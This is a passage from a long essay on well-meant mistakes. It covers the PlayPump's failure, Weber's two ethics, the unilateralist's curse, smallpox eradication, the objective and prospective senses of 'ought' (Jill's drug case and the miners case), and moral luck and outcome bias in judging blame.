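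UNICEF considered the PlayPump robust and inventive but thought the promoters' plans for it needed "serious and urgent revision". Each pump cost about $14,000, enough for several boreholes with ordinary hand pumps. In Zambia, users at 63% of the sites UNICEF visited said nobody had consulted them properly and they preferred their old hand pump. Three-quarters of the Zambian tanks had no advertisements, and three-quarters had no contact details for the repair team. At one site, adults were paying children to play on the pump.

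UNICEF recommended that the PlayPump stay in a pilot phase outside South Africa, but the promoters stepped up their fundraising instead. The Mozambican government later had 100 pumps inspected, and FRONTLINE/World's *Reporter's Interview* reports that none had water in its tank. Some had been out of service for up to 17 months. PBS's *Extended Interviews* reports that Save the Children had planned to install 80 pumps in Mozambique but stopped at 42 after hearing about problems. All of its pumps worked in December 2007, but only 13 did when a reporter returned.

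Trevor Field, the South African businessman behind the pump, said that these few dozen failures were an exception among about 1,500 pumps installed, and that Save the Children had chosen bad sites. He may be partly right. A British charity that puts PlayPumps only in schools with at least 350 pupils says they work well, although it is judging its own programme.

Installers often removed a working hand pump to make room for a PlayPump, which left people without a reserve and made it harder to compare the two. Women in one Mozambican village called the repair line and got no answer. But UNICEF could criticise the scheme without fear of punishment, a journalist could film the dry taps, and donors could stop paying. The campaign ended in late 2009, about three years after it was announced. The villagers in Mozambique got their hand pumps back, and the Case Foundation admitted that it had fallen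 short of its goals. The foundation gave money to Water For People, a charity that offers the PlayPump as one option among several.

### Conviction and responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich, Max Weber (1919) described two ways politicians can think about the results of their actions. Someone who follows an *ethic of conviction* does what their principles require and doesn't feel answerable for what follows. If a pure intention leads to a bad result, they blame the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an *ethic of responsibility* has to answer for the foreseeable results of their actions and plan for people's ordinary failings.

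Weber's example is a revolutionary trade unionist. Even if you prove to him that his strike will strengthen his enemies and make life worse for his own class, it will make no impression on him. Weber didn't think this attitude was always contemptible, but he thought it dangerous in politics, because politicians use force and often need morally doubtful means to reach good ends. He told the students that anyone who believes that good can come only from good, and evil only from evil, is a political infant. He also noticed that believers in pure principle can suddenly call for one last act of violence to end all violence.

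Brassard (2012), in *Max Weber and the Moral Dimensions of Politics as a Vocation*, notes that Weber calls the ethics of conviction and responsibility irreconcilably opposed and seems to favour responsibility through most of the lecture. Near the end, though, Weber says that they complement each other and that only someone with both has a true calling for politics. A politician can't learn which consequences are worth wanting by counting them, and one without convictions may end up pursuing power for its own sake. Weber admired the mature person who feels the full weight of the consequences and still, at some point, refuses to go further.

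When Mao blamed his subordinates for the deaths of 1960, he came close to Weber's picture of conviction without responsibility. The Case Foundation's admission is closer to what Weber wanted. But taking responsibility for foreseeable results helps only if the politician foresees them correctly. Mao did think about consequences in 1958, but he expected a bigger harvest.

### The unilateralist's curse

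Spreading power among several bodies can bring a different danger if each can act alone in a way that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who misjudged the risk for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland.

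Suppose that an act would be harmful and that each of *N* well-meaning bodies has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent, the probability that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If any one of ten bodies can carry out a harmful act alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly doing so, the chance that the act happens is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

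Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from how harmful the act is. Each body's estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error, and it acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each body has a 16% chance of acting. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four bodies and 58% with five. As with the optimizer's curse, errors that average zero can still do damage, because whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate.

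The result changes if the bodies tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same reports. The middle column below shows the case where they all rely on one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Number of bodies | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
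| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Shared errors therefore make a harmful act less likely, but they also remove the disagreement that could warn of a mistake. If ten bodies with independent errors took a vote, the chance that six or more would wrongly approve the act is about 1 in 7,000. If they always made the same error, the chance would still be 1 in 10, and the vote would be unanimous. Chadwick and Simon ran separate sewers in London, but both believed in miasma and flushed the sewage into the river.

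Bostrom and colleagues suggest that well-meaning bodies in this position should be more reluctant to act alone, for example by accepting a majority vote. They admit that history may not support them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's position in the Vietnam War was, and most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the historical record its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that more of it did good. The second reply fits the Great Leap well, because China in 1959 needed more officials who would disobey.

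The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of ten bodies can block a good act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it 65% of the time.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication needed almost every government to take part, and it worked. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, the disease was still killing around two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. No village or small charity could have done this, because travellers would have kept bringing the disease back.

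The organisers of the smallpox campaign first planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. This plan was partly wrong, and the campaign's size helped them find out. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, ran short of vaccine, so he had his teams look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each one. Transmission there stopped within months, with less than half the population vaccinated. The organisers tried the method elsewhere, and it became central to the campaign.

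They also paid for checks that a poorer body couldn't have afforded. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine from many countries, found much of it too weak, and helped the makers improve it. Separate teams went back to see whether the vaccinators had done their work. Local officials had often hidden outbreaks to avoid blame, so the campaign offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. In the campaign's last years in South Asia, however, some teams vaccinated people by force.

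Smallpox was also an unusually good target. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and vaccination left a scar that anyone could check. If a method failed, new cases appeared within weeks. The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, begun in 1955, had equally good intentions and a great deal of money, and it relied heavily on spraying houses with insecticide. Mosquitoes became resistant, and many people carried the parasite without obvious symptoms. The campaign saved many lives, but in 1969 the WHO dropped worldwide eradication as a near-term goal.

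## Is an act wrong if it was meant well but rested on a mistake?

Doctors once prescribed certain heart drugs to save lives, and they had good reason to expect success. A trial later found that the drugs were deadly. Few people would call those doctors wicked, but they may still have done the wrong thing.

Philosophers disagree about this because they use three standards for what a person ought to do. The *objective ought* depends on the facts. By that standard the doctors acted wrongly, since the drugs were killing people. The *prospective ought* depends on the available evidence, so prescribing the drugs was right until the trial reported and wrong afterwards. The *subjective ought* depends on the person's own beliefs, so a doctor who read about the trial and sincerely refused to believe it would be right to go on prescribing the drugs.

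Spelman writes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that philosophers have traditionally stated the leading moral theories in objective terms. This is appealing because people who wonder what to do usually want to know what will help, not just what they think will help.

### How Ross changed his mind

The British philosopher W. D. Ross first accepted the objective standard but later gave it up. His example was a person who has promised to return a borrowed book. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, quotes Ross's 1930 conclusion: "Success and failure are the only test". On this view, a borrower who posts the book carelessly has done their duty if it arrives, and one who packs it carefully has failed if it gets lost. Ross admitted that this sounded odd, but thought he could explain it by saying that the careful borrower's act was morally better, though not right.

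Ross had moved completely to the subjective standard by 1935–36, when he gave the Aberdeen lectures published as *Foundations of Ethics*. He credited Prichard's *Duty and Ignorance of Fact* (1932), and his lecture *The General Nature of What Is Right* reproduces Prichard's argument.

Prichard starts from ordinary moral rules, such as the rule that people should support their parents if their parents are poor. Taken literally, this rule applies to me only if my parents are poor and something I can do would help them. I may not know that they are poor, and strictly speaking I can never know that I would help them, because any money I send might go astray. So if duties depend on the facts, I can never know that I have a particular duty. I may also have duties I don't suspect, including a duty to do something I firmly believe is wrong. Ross points out that I could still know the general rule,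 but not that it applied to me now.

Prichard then describes a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. By the objective standard, the driver has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic, so a driver who slows down and finds the road empty had no duty to do so. Hardly anyone thinks this way about precautions for other people's safety. We think the driver should slow down because there may be traffic. But Prichard believed that probabilities don't exist in nature, and that calling something probable only describes the speaker's state of mind. He concluded that the duty must come from the driver's thoughts.

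Prichard defended the idea, which may seem strange, that thinking something about an act could make it a duty. He argued that people can be obliged only to try, since even an attempt to move a hand will fail if the person has unknowingly become paralysed. He also argued that an obligation belongs to the person and not to the act, so it can depend on what the person thinks. Ross agreed with both points but considered the first sufficient.

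Zimmerman accepts that the driver has a duty to slow down, but thinks Prichard and Ross drew the wrong conclusion from it. Even if probabilities aren't facts in nature, they can depend on the evidence a person has, however that person interprets it. For example, a driver might feel certain, for no reason, that main roads are always empty at night, but this driver still has evidence of danger and ought to slow down.

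Zimmerman also lists several problems with the subjective standard. If it were correct, people could hardly ever be mistaken about their duties, so there would be little point in conscientiously trying to work them out. Someone with no beliefs about what to do would have no duties at all. And any act, however vile, would be right for a person who believed in it.

Ross could have avoided part of this last problem by choosing a narrower version he considered, on which an act is right if it would be right in the situation as the agent believes it to be. He chose instead the version on which an act is right if the agent thinks it is. The imaginary official knowingly flushes sewage into the river because he thinks deaths in Rotherhithe don't matter. He acts rightly by Ross's standard but wrongly by the narrower one, which excuses only factual mistakes. But even by the narrower standard, a man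 acts rightly if he kills his neighbour because he believes, on no evidence, that the neighbour is about to poison the town's water.

### The doctor and the miners

G. E. Moore, who held the objective view, had a reply to examples like Prichard's driver. If someone speeds out of a side road and the main road happens to be empty, we can blame the driver for taking the risk without calling the act wrong. This is a good reply, because whether someone deserves blame is often a separate question from whether the act was wrong. But it works less well for an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991, which *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) discusses at length.

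Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will partially cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, a partial cure 8 and death −100.

| Drug | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Partial cure for certain | 8 |
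| B | Half a chance of a full cure, half a chance of death | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 |
| C | The same as B | −45 |

Nearly everyone agrees that Jill ought to prescribe drug A. She would have to be more than 98% sure which of the other two drugs was the cure before prescribing it was worth the risk. Yet by the objective standard she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, so prescribing A is wrong. Jill knows this, because she knows that either B or C would do better than A. To treat her patient sensibly, she must therefore do what she knows is objectively wrong, whereas Prichard's driver can slow down without knowing whether this is objectively right.

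The miners case has the same structure. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) discusses a version in which a flood threatens ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and kills one miner.

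Blocking either shaft has an even chance of saving all ten miners or none, so it saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, even though they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone. Andrić adds that if they guessed and happened to save all ten, we would be glad of the result but still think they were wrong to gamble. Zimmerman makes a similar point about a doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two risky options. The patient might do well but would still have every right to be angry on learning how the doctor chose.

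Mason explains these judgements by separating goodness from rightness. A cured patient is better off than a half-cured one, whatever anybody knows, so goodness doesn't depend on the agent. But when we call an act right, we are telling someone to do it, and we can take people's ignorance into account when we tell them what to do. She compares Jill's choice with that of a tennis player who can either play a safe strategy that wins many points but loses the match, or guess between two others, one of which would win it. The player should gamble because losing narrowly is worth nothing, but Jill shouldn't, because a partial cure is worth a great deal to her patient.

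Jackson's case doesn't show whether Jill's duty depends on her evidence or on her beliefs, because her beliefs fit her evidence. Mason prefers evidence because a person's actual beliefs "could be crazy". She asks what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, and doesn't require perfect rationality. Zimmerman similarly asks which beliefs the agent's evidence would justify.

Jill and the rescuers know which facts they are missing, whereas Chadwick and the heart doctors, in the earlier cases, were confident and wrong. Andrić contrasts the rescuers with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid doing either. Oedipus thinks he acted wrongly once he learns the truth, but the rescuers can still think they were right to block neither shaft after they learn where the miners were. Andrić doesn't try to explain this difference.

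It would be odd, though, if the right standard changed as people became more confident. Suppose the rescuers have good evidence that the miners are 99% likely to be in shaft A. Blocking A would now save 9.9 miners on average, so they block it, but the miners are in B and all of them drown. If what the rescuers ought to do depended on the evidence when the odds were even, it should also depend on the evidence at 99%. Their horror afterwards is a reaction to what happened, and perhaps Oedipus's is too.

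### The objectivists' reply

*Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, by the philosopher Peter Graham, is the fullest recent defence of the objective view. In his main example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that someone has connected the switch to a bomb, which kills twenty people. An objectivist would say that Chen acted wrongly but isn't to blame, and that Chen would even have deserved blame for refusing to help. Graham thinks blameless wrongdoing is common. If you take someone's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like yours, you violate the owner's rights, although nobody should be indignant with you.

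Graham can also recommend the safe drug, because he thinks conscientious people care about how wrong an act is and will accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one. We could measure how wrong each choice is by how far it falls short of the best choice. Drug A falls short by 2, while a drug that kills the patient falls short by 110. Each risky drug has a 50% chance of killing the patient, so it falls short by 55 on average. Jill should therefore choose A, even though doing so is slightly wrong.

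Mason replies that this is her own view in clumsier language. If wrongs have sizes that Jill can weigh against probabilities, Graham agrees with Mason about what Jill ought to do and only insists on calling it wrong. If wrongs can be ranked but have no sizes, Jill can't tell when a lesser wrong is worth accepting. Mason seems right that they disagree about little except the word "wrong".

Graham's argument from advice is more of a challenge. Suppose I have promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all my evidence indicates it isn't 6 yet. You know it is, and you tell me I am obliged to turn on the light. This sounds true, and it sounds as if I had the obligation before you spoke. Mason answers that you are really telling me what your evidence supports. If a trusted colleague told Jill to prescribe drug B, Jill would ask how the colleague knew. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective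 Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, adds that people also give such advice when they know only a little more than the person they advise. They recommend what looks best on their own incomplete evidence, which may not be what is best.

The prospective view also has a problem. In *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011), Holly Smith explains that Zimmerman's main argument is that a conscientious person never deliberately does what they believe is wrong, so Jill's choice of the safe drug can't be wrong. Smith turns this argument against him with the case of Harry, a doctor whose patient has a tremor. If he does nothing, she may lose the use of a foot. Either of the two available treatments might instead leave her without the use of a hand. Harry has no idea how likely these outcomes are, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing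 doesn't have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid risking a hand, even though he knows that this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard.

Mason accepts that such cases are possible and concludes that no standard has to be usable by everyone. Her argument relies on the importance of risk, so it withstands Smith's objection better than Zimmerman's does. Zimmerman (2006) concedes that there may be no very helpful answer for people who don't know what they ought to do.

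### Several oughts, each with its own job

Philosophers may not have to choose a single standard. Chappell thinks you objectively ought to make the best decision, the one a fully informed observer would hope you make. In a second sense, you ought to make the most sensible decision given your evidence, and ignoring this ought shows that something has gone wrong in your thinking. He is less interested in oughts that depend even more on the agent's point of view, because they risk becoming trivial.

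Mason thinks the prospective standard is the best account of moral rightness, but she agrees that people use "right" in all three ways. If Jill later learns that a patient's blood type determines which drug works, she may say that B would have been the right one, which is useful to know for her next patient. Her patient may say that she was right to give him A. We might say that an army officer with a badly misguided idea of his duty did the right thing, in a sense, by following his conscience.

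Zimmerman and Graham disagree about what makes acts wrong, but both reject splitting "ought" into an objective and a subjective sense. They think a conscientious person who asks what to do is asking one question. If you tell Jill that she objectively ought to prescribe B and subjectively ought to prescribe A, she will still want to know which to prescribe.

That objection shows that only one ought can settle a decision, but the others can still be useful for other purposes. Jill should prescribe A, and can use the objective standard later to learn from the result. In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer give another reason not to decide by the objective standard. The rescuers know that, objectively, they ought to block the shaft with the miners in it. It seems to follow that they objectively ought to block a shaft, which they could easily do. But that would mean gambling with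 ten lives. So people can know something about what they objectively ought to do and still be right not to do it.

### Two people with the same false belief

The three standards differ most clearly when two people share a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a feverish child a spoonful of syrup, believing it is medicine. Both syrups are poisonous, and both children fall seriously ill. Ana's bottle came sealed from a pharmacy with the correct label, but the factory had filled it with the wrong liquid. Ben found his unlabeled bottle at the back of a cupboard and simply felt sure it was medicine. Both had tablets in the house that they knew were safe.

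| Standard | Ana, who had good evidence | Ben, who had none |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Wrong | Wrong |
| The available evidence | Right | Wrong |
| The agent's beliefs | Right | Right |

Under the objective standard, Ana and Ben both acted wrongly because both syrups were poisonous. If both bottles had contained medicine, both acts would have been right, even though Ben was reckless. Their sincerity makes no difference under this standard, since giving a child the same poison out of spite would also have been wrong. The prospective standard judges Ana and Ben differently, and would do so even if Ben's syrup had turned out to be medicine. Only the subjective standard judges them alike because both were sincere. Anyone who thinks that sincerely trying to help is enough to make an act right must therefore accept that Ben acted as rightly as Ana.

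Even the subjective standard doesn't require a kind motive. In an earlier essay, *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), Prichard said that people who pay their bills only because they fear the county court have still done what they ought to do. Similarly, if Ben believed the syrup was the best treatment but gave it only to stop the child's crying and get some sleep, his act would still be right by the subjective standard.

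The prospective standard gives the most plausible verdict on Ana and Ben, but it is hard to apply without knowing which evidence counts as available, a question Zimmerman leaves open. Suppose a family doctor told parents in 1975 to put babies to sleep on their fronts. If everything in print was available, including the early studies of infant sleeping positions that nobody had put together, the advice was wrong. If only what a busy doctor could be expected to have read was available, it was probably right. Perhaps some doctors should have looked further, which bears on whether their ignorance excuses them. But Zimmerman thinks that a person who ought to have found something out earlier, and didn't, should still act on the evidence they have now.

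## Should the result change how much we blame someone who meant well?

Ben gave a feverish child poison from an unlabelled bottle only because he felt sure it was medicine, and the child ended up in hospital. Suppose Clare does the same, but her child hates the taste, spits the syrup out and is fine. Both meant well, held the same false belief and took the same risk, and neither controlled whether the child swallowed the syrup. Most people would still be much angrier with Ben.

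Ana bought a sealed bottle from a pharmacy that was labeled as medicine but contained poison. Suppose Dan buys a bottle from the same faulty batch, but his child spits it out. Hardly anyone would blame either parent, but Ana will probably feel terrible for years and Dan won't. A good account of blame should explain both pairs of cases.

### Kant and Adam Smith

Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) starts from a passage in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant says that a good will is good because of its willing, not because of what it achieves. Even if bad luck stopped it from achieving anything, it "would sparkle like a jewel in its own right". But he adds that a good will is more than a wish and requires "the summoning of all the means in our power".

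That condition matters for people who are mistaken. Ben could have used the safe tablets he had in the house, so he hardly summoned all the means in his power, though Ana arguably did. Careless people with kind hearts can therefore take less comfort from Kant's passage than it first seems. The passage also describes a will that lacks the power to do good, which is less troubling than a will that does harm through a false belief.

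Adam Smith reached a similar view in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which Crisp quotes at length in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*. Smith says that praise or blame could belong to a person's intention, the movement of their body or the consequences. He rules out the movement because a man pulls a trigger whether he shoots a bird or a person, and he rules out the consequences because they depend on luck, which leaves the intention. Smith thought everyone would accept this "equitable maxim" in the abstract, but admitted that hardly anyone sticks to it in particular cases. Seeing what happened nearly always makes us think better or worse of the person who did it.

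Smith thought this inconsistency was useful. If people resented bad intentions as much as bad actions, they would constantly suspect one another and nobody would be safe. Blaming people more when they cause harm also encourages them to be careful. Crisp objects that Smith never properly explains why usefulness should override justice. The objection is fair, but Smith was probably right that this blame encourages care, since a parent who expects full credit for meaning well, whatever happens, has less reason to check what is in the bottle.

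### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Nagel saw the same conflict but thought it went deeper. Most of us believe people deserve moral judgement only for what they control, which philosophers call the *control principle*. The principle implies that we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in ways neither controls. We often apply it without thinking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes once you learn somebody pushed her.

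Yet we also judge people for things that depend largely on luck. Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If nothing happens, he has little to reproach himself for, but if a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have only been careless if it hasn't. Nagel thinks these judgements are more than a passing reaction to bad news, because we can say in advance how we would judge the person in each case.

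He suggests that, in cases of negligence, blame roughly equals the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. This fits Ana and Dan, who have no fault and so get no blame however badly things turn out. It doesn't quite fit Clare, who surely deserves some blame but gets none under this formula because she caused no harm. Still, the formula seems close to how people react, since harm makes an existing fault look worse to them but doesn't create one.

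Nagel also discusses Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement in 1938 hoping to keep the peace. Nagel says that if Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but his act would not be the great moral disaster that made his name famous. This example is less convincing than the bath. Chamberlain would certainly be less notorious if Hitler had died, but he might deserve just as much blame.

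Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck. If we set each one aside in turn, there is less and less to judge Ben for.

| Kind of luck | What Ben didn't control | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant: how an action turns out | Whether the child swallowed the syrup | His decision to give it |
| Circumstantial: the situations a person faces | The fever, and the unlabelled bottle in the cupboard | What he would do in such a situation |
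| Constitutive: the kind of person one is | The genes and upbringing that made him hasty | A bare act of will |
| Causal: how earlier events shape what one does | Whatever led up to that act of will | Nothing |

Each step looks reasonable. If we shouldn't blame Ben more than Clare because of what a child did with a spoonful of syrup, it seems unfair to blame him more than an equally hasty parent whose cupboard happened to be empty. So we judge both for being hasty, but neither chose to be. Nagel concludes that the area we can legitimately judge shrinks "to an extensionless point".

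Nagel thinks we can't drop the control principle to avoid its extreme conclusion, because whenever we notice that someone lacked control, we feel that this matters in itself. He believes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

Crisp accepts only the first step. He thinks that morality concerns what a person wills in the situation they are in, so the result doesn't count, but the situation and the person's character don't excuse them. He compares a driver who runs a red light and kills someone with one who stops in time because she is naturally attentive and well trained. Nobody thinks the first driver should be excused because she wasn't born attentive.

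Critics reply that this line is arbitrary, because Ben controlled neither the bottle in the cupboard nor the child's reaction. But the child reacted after Ben had chosen, so we can ignore the reaction and still judge his choice. If we also ignore everything that shaped his choice, we have nothing left to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López defends a similar line by accepting moral luck only where we couldn't hold people responsible without it.

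### Gauguin and the lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, and Nagel's essay began as a reply to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams wanted to challenge the idea that morality is both immune to luck and more important than anything else. He imagined a painter, based loosely on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in serious hardship and moves to a South Sea island to become a great artist. Nobody can tell beforehand whether he will succeed, and Williams claimed that only success could justify the choice.

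Only some kinds of failure would count against the painter's choice, though. If he finds island life so distracting that his work gets worse, he was wrong about himself and his project, and his choice was unjustified. If an accident injures him before he has really begun, we never find out whether he was right. Williams called luck that arises within the project *intrinsic* and luck from outside it *extrinsic*.

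Williams was writing about whether the choice was rational, and thought it might remain morally wrong even if the paintings were superb. But his claim is doubtful even as an account of rationality. We would normally ask what the painter knew about his talent when he left. If he had never painted, a masterpiece ten years later wouldn't make his decision sensible. Nagel objected that a moral justification must be one the painter could have stated in advance, such as "if I become great, leaving them will have been all right", and few people would accept that from a man leaving his children.

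In Williams's second case, which has lasted better, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He feels what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a bystander wouldn't feel, because he regrets something he himself did. He may also want to make amends. His friends will tell him it wasn't his fault, but would think less of him if he shrugged and said that he had driven carefully. Adam Smith had noticed this too, and described a man who kills someone by pure accident and then looks after the victim's family.

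Agent-regret seems the right response for many people who meant well but were mistaken. A doctor who spent years prescribing the heart drugs that turned out to be deadly probably killed some patients. A decent doctor would be haunted by that, but he wouldn't have to think he deserved blame.

Crisp traces the feeling to ancient ideas of pollution, such as the rules in Leviticus that make a woman unclean after childbirth, and thinks it is no more justified than they are. His example of the opposite mistake is a driver who unknowingly crushes a detonator while backing out of her drive, which saves a school full of children from a bomb. The school may treat her as a heroine, although she only reversed her car.

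She deserves no moral credit. But Crisp's history doesn't show that agent-regret is a mistake. A feeling with a bad origin can still be useful, and this one leads people to help those they have hurt. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks there is a virtue in taking responsibility for more than one is strictly to blame for, much as a generous person gives more than justice requires. This virtue seems to describe the doctor better than the idea of pollution does.

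### More to answer for, or more to blame?

Michael Zimmerman, who defended the prospective ought, explains Ben and Clare by separating what people are responsible for (scope) from how responsible they are (degree). Khoury quotes him in *Moral Luck* as saying that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". On this view, Ben is responsible for a child's illness and Clare isn't, but they are equally blameworthy.

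Matthew Talbert defends a similar conclusion with a case of two assassins who shoot the same victim. If either shot alone would have killed the victim, philosophers disagree about how much each assassin contributed to the death. It would be odd if we had to settle that dispute before judging how blameworthy the assassins were, so Talbert argues that causing the death can't be what makes them blameworthy. The same seems true of Ben. If a doctor discovered that the child was already falling ill and that the syrup did only half the damage, Ben would have been just as careless.

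Zimmerman also thinks people are blameworthy for what they would freely have done if their luck had been different, so the hasty parent with the empty cupboard is as blameworthy as Ben. Khoury points out that, with different luck, each of us would have done almost any act, good or bad, so on this view everyone is extremely blameworthy and extremely praiseworthy. This is a good reason to accept Zimmerman's distinction without accepting his further claim.

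Other philosophers say that results matter only as evidence of how careless somebody was, which we rarely know. Suppose that half of all parents are careless with medicine, and that in a given year 10% of careless parents and 1% of careful ones poison a child. Learning only that a parent has poisoned a child raises the chance that the parent is careless from 50% to about 91%, while learning only that a parent hasn't lowers it only slightly, to about 48%. So it is reasonable to suspect Ben more than Clare when we first hear about them. But once we know that they took the same risk with identical bottles, the harm is no further evidence about either parent, and blaming Ben more would count the same evidence twice. It would also be unfair to go on suspecting Ana after the pharmacy has confirmed her story.

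Robert Hartman argues that moral luck is real, using an example of three people who each set out to shoot someone dead. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird gets in the way. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman expects us to agree that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. If luck can affect blame in that case, he argues, it can also make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. By the same reasoning, it can make Clare less blameworthy than Ben.

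The argument depends on its first step, which is easy to reject. Sneezy had formed the same plan and was about to carry it out, so many people would blame her just as much as Off-Target. Circumstantial luck is more plausible in a case like Nagel's businessman, who moved from Germany to Argentina in 1930 and so never had the chance to become a Nazi officer. But he and the officer he might have been lived very different lives and made different choices, whereas Off-Target and Bulls-Eye did exactly the same thing.

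Michael Otsuka defends a more attractive version of the view that moral luck is real. He thinks results can increase blame only for people who could have avoided blame altogether. Ana did nothing wrong given the evidence she had, so the harm to her child can't make her blameworthy. Ben could have used the tablets but chose to gamble, so on Otsuka's view the bad result can increase his blame. This view protects careful people from blame for bad luck and matches our feelings about Ben. But Clare made the same gamble, and it is hard to see why her child's dislike of the syrup should make her less blameworthy than Ben. Ben owes his child more than Clare owes hers, and he has more to regret. Zimmerman's distinction can explain both differences without implying that Ben deserves more blame.

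### Is it luck to have misleading evidence?

Ana is blameless because a sealed bottle with a proper label misled her. She had no control over how convincing the factory's mistake looked. If the label had fallen off, she might have had doubts, and giving the syrup anyway would have been careless. So she was also lucky to have the evidence that excuses her.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that luck can affect what evidence people have, but says that nobody finds this troubling. Nagel was troubled by a related point, that causes outside our control ultimately produce all our beliefs. He compared the problem of moral luck to the problem of whether we can know anything.

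Luck in what evidence is available can make a big difference to how much we blame someone. Imagine two equally kind and diligent officials who each order sewage into a river that people drink from, one in February 1849 and the other in 1856. The second could have read Snow's figures from South London, but the first couldn't. If we blame only the second, we do so partly because of when he held the job.

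That seems acceptable for the same reason Crisp's line does. Evidence is part of the situation in which a person chooses, and we judge what they do with it. The 1856 official had a chance to find out the truth and didn't take it. People also influence what evidence they get, for example by deciding whom to consult, so a person who avoids bad news can't attribute all their ignorance to luck. Whether they are to blame for it is a further question.

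### What people do when they judge

Philosophers who argue about moral luck usually assume that most people blame Ben more than Clare. Psychologists have tested this assumption, and their results depend on how they ask the question.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies in which students rated other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation should relieve his pain and add years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Students thought the doctor had reasoned better when the man lived than when he died. They knew they had all the information the doctor had, and those asked said results shouldn't affect their ratings.

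In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these experiments online with 692 people and found a larger effect than in the original. Results influenced the judgments even of people who said that results shouldn't count.

For *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman wrote stories that varied what a person wanted, what they believed would happen and what did happen. In one, a woman is welding metal with a partner, and the versions differ in whether she wants to burn the partner's hand, whether she expects to and whether she does. People judged whether the act was wrong mainly from her beliefs and desires, but when deciding how much blame or punishment she deserved, they also considered whether she had caused harm.

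Cushman and colleagues found something similar with real money in 2009. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die was likely to give a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could give any of the three. The second player saw the choice of die and the resulting split, and could then add to or subtract from the first player's money. Second players responded to both, but a selfish split changed their response much more than the choice of a selfish die did. A second player who got a selfish split had just lost out, though, so their response isn't quite the same as judging a stranger.

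Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery suspected that these effects depend on seeing one case at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they gave some participants two stories that differed only in the result and asked them to compare the two people. Participants tended to find both equally blameworthy. Other participants read only one story, and those who read the harmful version gave more blame. But they also thought the person had been more negligent, which explained nearly all of the difference in blame. Kneer and Machery found that the result affected judgments about punishment more than judgments about blame.

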